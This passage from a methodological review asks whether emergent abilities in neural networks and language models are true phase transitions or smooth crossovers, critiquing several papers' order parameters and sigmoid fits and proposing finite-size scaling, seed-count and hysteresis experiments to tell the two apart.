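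The measurements place the change only somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5 behave the same way, but neither comes in a size between those two.

A difference in design could also explain the split. The three smaller models use one table of vectors for both input and output tokens, while the three larger models use two separate tables. At a very high temperature, every token is equally likely, regardless of what the model has learned. If t comes from the input table, as the paper's notation suggests, the energy at that temperature depends only on that table. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the energy would be much lower if the vectors tended even slightly to point the same way. Training models of one design at several sizes between 3 and 7 billion parameters would separate the effect of size from that of design.

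A newer paper, *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026), claims a different threshold. It compares scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, with scores on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common misconceptions. For each pair of adjacent sizes in a model family, Amin divides the change in TruthfulQA score by the change in HellaSwag score. The ratio is negative for small models and positive for large ones, crossing zero at 3.5 billion parameters in the Pythia family, 0.12 billion in OPT and 7 billion in Falcon.

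The ratio can cross zero without a phase transition. If truthfulness falls and then rises as models grow, the ratio crosses zero at the bottom of the dip, however gentle the dip is. Amin's formula for the ratio is proportional to log(N/N_c), which passes smoothly through zero at N = N_c. The 95% interval for Pythia's critical size runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, and its upper end is beyond the largest model in the family. The sixtyfold difference in critical size between families suggests that parameter count alone isn't the right control parameter.

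Dividing both scores by the model's width (the length of its internal vectors) changes their correlation in Pythia from −0.989 to +0.963. Amin interprets this as a sign that narrow models cause the conflict, but concedes that dividing two scores by the same growing number can itself create a positive correlation.

### Order parameters that can mislead

Alpay and Kilictas measure how unevenly a layer's output h, a list of d numbers, is spread over its entries:

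Ω = 1 − (sum of |h_i|) / (√d × length of h).

Ω is 0 if all entries have the same magnitude and close to 1 if a single entry dominates. In the 30-billion-parameter model, Ω jumps from 0.69 to 0.90 near layer 20, and in an 11-billion-parameter model it rises from 0.63 to 0.81. In the smaller models it never exceeds 0.75, which Alpay and Kilictas chose as a practical threshold. They interpret high values as a sign that the model has formed stable internal "objects" that support reasoning.

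One unusually large entry could produce the same jump. Suppose h has 4,096 entries and all but one follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. If the remaining entry grows from 160 to 600, Ω rises from 0.69 to 0.90. To show that the jump matters for reasoning, the researchers would have to suppress the large entries and check whether reasoning fails.

Alpay and Kilictas give a finite-size scaling formula for Ω, with parameter count as N, but they don't fit it to data. Under the formula, Ω before the threshold should shrink towards zero as models grow, yet it is higher in their 30-billion-parameter model (0.69) than in their 11-billion one (0.63). This comparison doesn't support the formula, but it can't refute it either, because it covers only two models, with different designs and training data.

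Hong and Hong trained their network to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They divided its output into windows of 21 words and counted the words in each window that occur in the training text ("correct") and those that don't ("incorrect"). Their main order parameter is the variance of each count divided by its mean. This ratio is 1 if the words occur at random, as in a Poisson distribution, and lower if they occur more regularly. For correct words the ratio started near 1 and ended well below it, and for incorrect words it did the opposite. The main change came between epochs 230 and 250, when the average length of correct words also rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters.

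The ratio would behave this way even if correct words always occurred at random. If each of the 21 places in a window holds a correct word with probability q, independently of the others, the count of correct words follows a binomial distribution, not a Poisson one. Its variance is 21q(1 − q) and its mean is 21q, so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − q for correct words and, by the same reasoning, q for incorrect ones. As q rises from near 0 to near 1, the first ratio falls from near 1 to near 0 and the second does the opposite. The "dispersion flip" may therefore reflect only that the network learned to spell.

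Hong and Hong also measured how far the whole distribution of counts departs from a Poisson distribution. They treat the agreement between the two measures as independent confirmation, but for randomly placed words, both measures depend only on q. The improvement in spelling is real and appeared in all five seeds, but results from one network size can't show whether it would sharpen in larger networks. Hong and Hong leave finite-size scaling and the order of the transition to future work.

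### Why a good sigmoid fit settles nothing

*Phase-Transitional Scaling* gives each ability a threshold and a sharpness. It reports that a sigmoid was the right form in 47 of 48 comparisons, and that sigmoids predicted new results four times as accurately as power laws. It also reports that curves from different architectures collapse onto a single curve, which accounts for 94% of the variance.

A sigmoid fits a real transition in a finite system just as well as it fits a crossover. In the perceptron with 100 weights, the probability of success as a function of load is close to a cumulative normal curve, which a logistic curve can match to within 0.01. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) gives an example with trained networks, in which a single neuron has to find a hidden direction in inputs of d numbers, given only the square of each input's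 component along that direction. The theory predicts that gradient descent starts to succeed at about six training examples per input dimension. Montanari and Wang trained 60 networks per setting, with d from 1,000 to 4,000, and fitted a sigmoid to the success rates at each d. The sigmoids are a convenient way to smooth the data, but the argument for a threshold rests on the calculation and its agreement with where the success rates rise.

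The collapse of the curves onto a single curve is weak evidence if each one is fitted with its own threshold and sharpness. Subtracting the threshold and multiplying by the sharpness turns every logistic curve into the same curve, whatever produced it. Finite-size scaling is a much stricter test, because one threshold and one exponent have to align the curves for all sizes. Fitting better than a power law is also weak evidence, because most test scores have a floor at the guessing level and a ceiling at 100%, which a sigmoid can follow and a power law can't.

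The paper attributes sharpness mainly to training dynamics. At a phase transition, the sharpness would have to grow without limit as the size of some system increased.

The flat part of a sigmoid can also hide two opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell, and then improved steadily. The two trends initially cancelled, so average performance stayed flat before rising steeply. A sigmoid may fit such a curve well even though no single threshold explains it.

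### Enlarging the network

In *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks*, Matsumura and Haga (2025) measured how the steepness of a change depends on network size, which the four claims leave out. They used echo state networks, in which the internal connections keep their random starting values and only the output weights are trained. The network receives a stream of bits and outputs whether the current bit differs from the one k steps earlier. A network that responds linearly to its input can't do this. Strong inputs make the nodes respond nonlinearly, so Matsumura and Haga varied the strength of the input weights, x. They also increased the number of nodes, N.

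They averaged the score over 10 to 50 random networks for each setting and fitted

score = a / (1 + exp(−b(ln x − c))).

The steepest slope grew as N^α, and its location moved towards zero as N^(−β). The shift alone makes a curve steeper, just as an earlier start did for induction heads, so the test is whether α is larger than β. It was larger for every delay k the researchers tried. In the fitted sigmoid, the steepest slope multiplied by its location equals a(b² − 1)/(4b), where a is the final score and b is the sharpness. If a stays about the same, α > β means that b keeps growing with N, whereas at a crossover b would level off. The sigmoid helps distinguish the two because the researchers fitted it at many sizes and tracked b.

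Matsumura and Haga also found a measurement artifact. In theory, a large network without noise should be able to do the task with extremely weak inputs, but their simulated networks failed below a certain input strength. That threshold fell when they repeated the calculation with more digits of precision, because rounding errors had been acting as noise.

The study is still not an adequate test for language models. Its control parameter is the strength of the inputs, not data or training time, and its internal connections are never trained. It also fits power laws only to networks of at least 2,200 nodes, and doesn't compare those fits with a curve that levels off.

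For trained networks, a team would vary training time or the amount of data and enlarge the width. The training settings have to change with the width, or wider networks may learn differently. The rules of maximal update parametrization (µP) scale the starting weights and learning rates so that internal features learn at a comparable rate at every width. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether good settings carry over to deeper networks, so it is safer to enlarge only the width.

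Existing studies give some evidence of what such an experiment would find. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, 2023) trained image and language models under µP without repeating data. As width grew, the loss curves, the predictions on individual examples and the attention patterns all approached fixed limits. A width of 128 was enough to come close to these limits on an easy image task, while a pass through a collection of Wikipedia articles took a width of about 4,000. According to *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), other studies have found that the infinite-width limit closely matches finite networks over long periods of training.

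If a circuit's strength also approaches a fixed, smooth curve as networks get wider, its rise can't become arbitrarily sharp, and the change is a crossover. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the emergence of induction heads can be understood in this large-width limit. A crossover is therefore more likely when training time varies and the task stays the same. The outcome is less predictable when the amount of data varies, because training loss did not converge with width when data was repeated.

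Theories that predict sharp thresholds increase more than the width. Montanari and Wang let the number of input dimensions grow. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) lets width and input dimension grow together. In its theory, a network learns to imitate another network whose features differ in importance. As data increases, the features become learnable one at a time, each with a jump, but the total error can still follow a power law overall. If the change doesn't narrow as width alone increases, a transition could still exist in the limit where the task grows too.

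### What to measure

The staircase in Nguyen and Barbier's theory is a reason to choose an order parameter for one circuit rather than use the total loss. For induction heads, a team could use random sequences that each appear twice in a row. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, guessing gives a loss of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats on the second copy, and perfect copying gives 0. The order parameter would be the part of the improvement over guessing that disappears when the team replaces the matching heads' output with its average. This number is continuous, comes from an intervention, and has the same scale in every network. To avoid the artifacts that can affect circuit measurements in Pythia, the team would score every head at every checkpoint and would not normalize each network's curve separately.

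As in the test proposed for induction heads, the relative width of the rise would be measured between 10% and 90% of the possible improvement, or between 0.7 and 6.2 nats. Networks that never reach 6.2 nats need to be reported separately, because leaving them out could make the rise look sharper.

Each seed should change the training examples as well as the starting weights. If the amount of data is the control parameter, each trained network gives only one point on the curve. The team then has to measure the width on the curve averaged over seeds, where differences in the threshold between seeds add to the width.

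The largest network determines how closely the measurements must be spaced. Suppose the rise takes 800 steps in the smallest network and is 5.6 times narrower in the largest, at the same position. The rise in the largest network then takes about 143 steps, so ten measurements within it require a checkpoint about every 14 steps.

### How many networks the test needs

Pythia's largest model has about 171 times as many parameters as its smallest. Over that range, a window that narrows as N^(−1/3), like the random graph's, would shrink by a factor of 5.6. A window that narrows as N^(−0.1) would shrink by a factor of 1.7, and the window of a simple crossover would not shrink.

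The number of seeds needed depends on how much the width of the rise varies between runs. Assume five sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale across the 171-fold range, and runs that typically differ from the average width by a factor of about 1.6 (a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm). For an 80% chance of detecting the narrowing at the usual 5% level, the test needs:

| Window narrows as | Shrinks over the range by a factor of | Seeds per size |
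|---|---|---|
| N^(−1/3) | 5.6 | 2 |
| N^(−0.1) | 1.7 | 12 |
| N^(−0.05) | 1.3 | 48 |

With 12 seeds per size, the 95% margin on the exponent is about ±0.07. A measured exponent of zero would then rule out narrowing like the random graph's, but not an exponent of 0.05.

The predicted narrowing also depends on what N measures. If only the width of a transformer grows, its parameter count grows roughly as the square of the width, so a 171-fold range in parameters is only a 13-fold range in width. Over that range, a window that narrows as N^(−1/3) would shrink 5.6-fold if N is the parameter count, but only 2.4-fold if N is the width.

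Finding that the window narrows is still not enough, because the window of a crossover can shrink for a while before it levels off. The following example compares a window that follows 0.5 × N^(−1/3) with one that follows 0.1 + 0.4 × N^(−1/2), where N = 1 is the smallest network:

| N | Window at a transition | Window at a crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3.6 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 13 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
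| 47 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 171 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The first three sizes barely help tell the two apart. A power law with an exponent of 0.26 would match the crossover to within 10% at all five sizes. Under the same assumptions, detecting the crossover's bend away from a power law takes about 60 seeds per size. Adding a sixth size, 3.6 times larger than the biggest, would reduce this to about 25 seeds per size, so extending the range helps more than adding seeds.

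The team should therefore compare at least three curves: a constant window, a window that shrinks to a positive limit, and a power law that goes to zero. They could follow Bi and colleagues, who used AIC to compare curves for modular addition, though only one of those curves levelled off. Small networks may also depart from the power law at a real transition. *From Approximation to Emergence* allows for this with a correction term proportional to N^(−ω), which shrinks as the system grows. Fitting this term requires still more network sizes, and leaving out the smallest networks is a simpler check.

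Even a large experiment would miss some transitions. *Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt, 2026) studies artificial grammars with N hidden symbols and random weights on the rules. As the weights become more unequal, the output changes from gibberish to structured text. Earlier simulations showed a smooth change that depended only weakly on N. Giorlandino and colleagues calculate that sharp transitions exist, but only when log N becomes large. Starting from 40 symbols, a 171-fold increase in N raises log N by a factor of only 2.4. The companion paper, *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), gives this as the reason finite grammars look like a crossover. These results are for grammars, not trained networks, but they show why a failure to find narrowing can only put a limit on the exponent.

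### Testing for a jump

If the window narrows, a hysteresis test can help show whether the transition is first-order. One group of networks would start with little data and gain examples in small steps, while another would start with plenty and lose examples in the same steps. If the transition is first-order, the first group should need more data to form the circuit than the second group needs to keep it.

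A trained network could produce such a gap without a transition. Once it has learned the general rule, its loss is low on any subset of the data, so removing examples causes almost no change. Training therefore needs weight decay or added noise throughout, so that a circuit the remaining data no longer supports can decay. The team would also repeat the sweep with, say, 4 and 16 times as many training steps at each stage. If the gap comes only from slow learning, it should close as the steps increase. At a first-order transition, the gap should last longer in wider networks, because the barrier between the two states is higher.

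A second check is whether the distribution over seeds has two peaks near the threshold, with a valley between them that deepens as the networks get wider. Networks from both peaks should end up in the same state far from the threshold, and if they don't, they are stuck.

### Enlarging the task

The natural way to test a claim about a critical model size is to enlarge the task. Researchers would pick a skill whose difficulty can be measured, such as storing a given number of facts, and train models of many sizes at each level of difficulty. For each level, they would find M_c, the model size at which half of the random seeds succeed. They would then plot the share of seeds that succeed against M/M_c, where M is model size, and check whether the rise narrows as the task grows.

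*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) uses part of this design. It varies the size of the state that a language-model agent has to track and finds that performance breaks down at a state size of about 9.8 for Llama-3 70B, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o-mini. Model size alone can't explain this order, since GPT-4o-mini is the smaller version of GPT-4o. These critical points also only locate the collapse and don't show that it is a transition. The rest of the design would be to repeat the sweep on models of many sizes from one family and compare the width of the breakdown as well as its location.

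The model sizes have to be closely spaced. Suppose a memory task behaves like the perceptron, so that the width of the rise, as a fraction of the critical size M_c, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of facts. If the rise spans 40% of M_c with 1,000 facts, it spans 2.5% with 256,000. Published model families would show an abrupt jump in both cases, because their members usually differ in size by a factor of two or three. A team that trains its own models can use much smaller steps by varying the layer width. In a network 1,000 neurons wide, adding one neuron to each layer increases the parameter count by about 0.2%.

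The other requirements are the same as in the experiments on width: a continuous order parameter on the same scale for every model, dozens of seeds near the threshold, and a comparison with a window whose width levels off. The models also have to be trained for long enough at every task size, or M_c will partly reflect how much training they got.

The team could test for hysteresis by shrinking trained models, removing a few neurons at a time and training further after each step. If these models keep the skill at sizes where models trained from scratch don't acquire it, then both states can persist at the same size, as at a first-order transition. It is also possible that small models can hold the solution but rarely learn it from scratch. Training models from scratch for longer, with more seeds, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

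For the claim about 7 billion parameters, the length of the generated text could serve as the task size. Sun and Haghighat kept it at 1,024 tokens. To test the claim, they could measure the energy for texts of 256 to 16,000 tokens, using a family of models with the same design and closely spaced sizes. If the boundary between the two kinds of behaviour is a transition in model size, it should sharpen around a fixed model size as the texts get longer.
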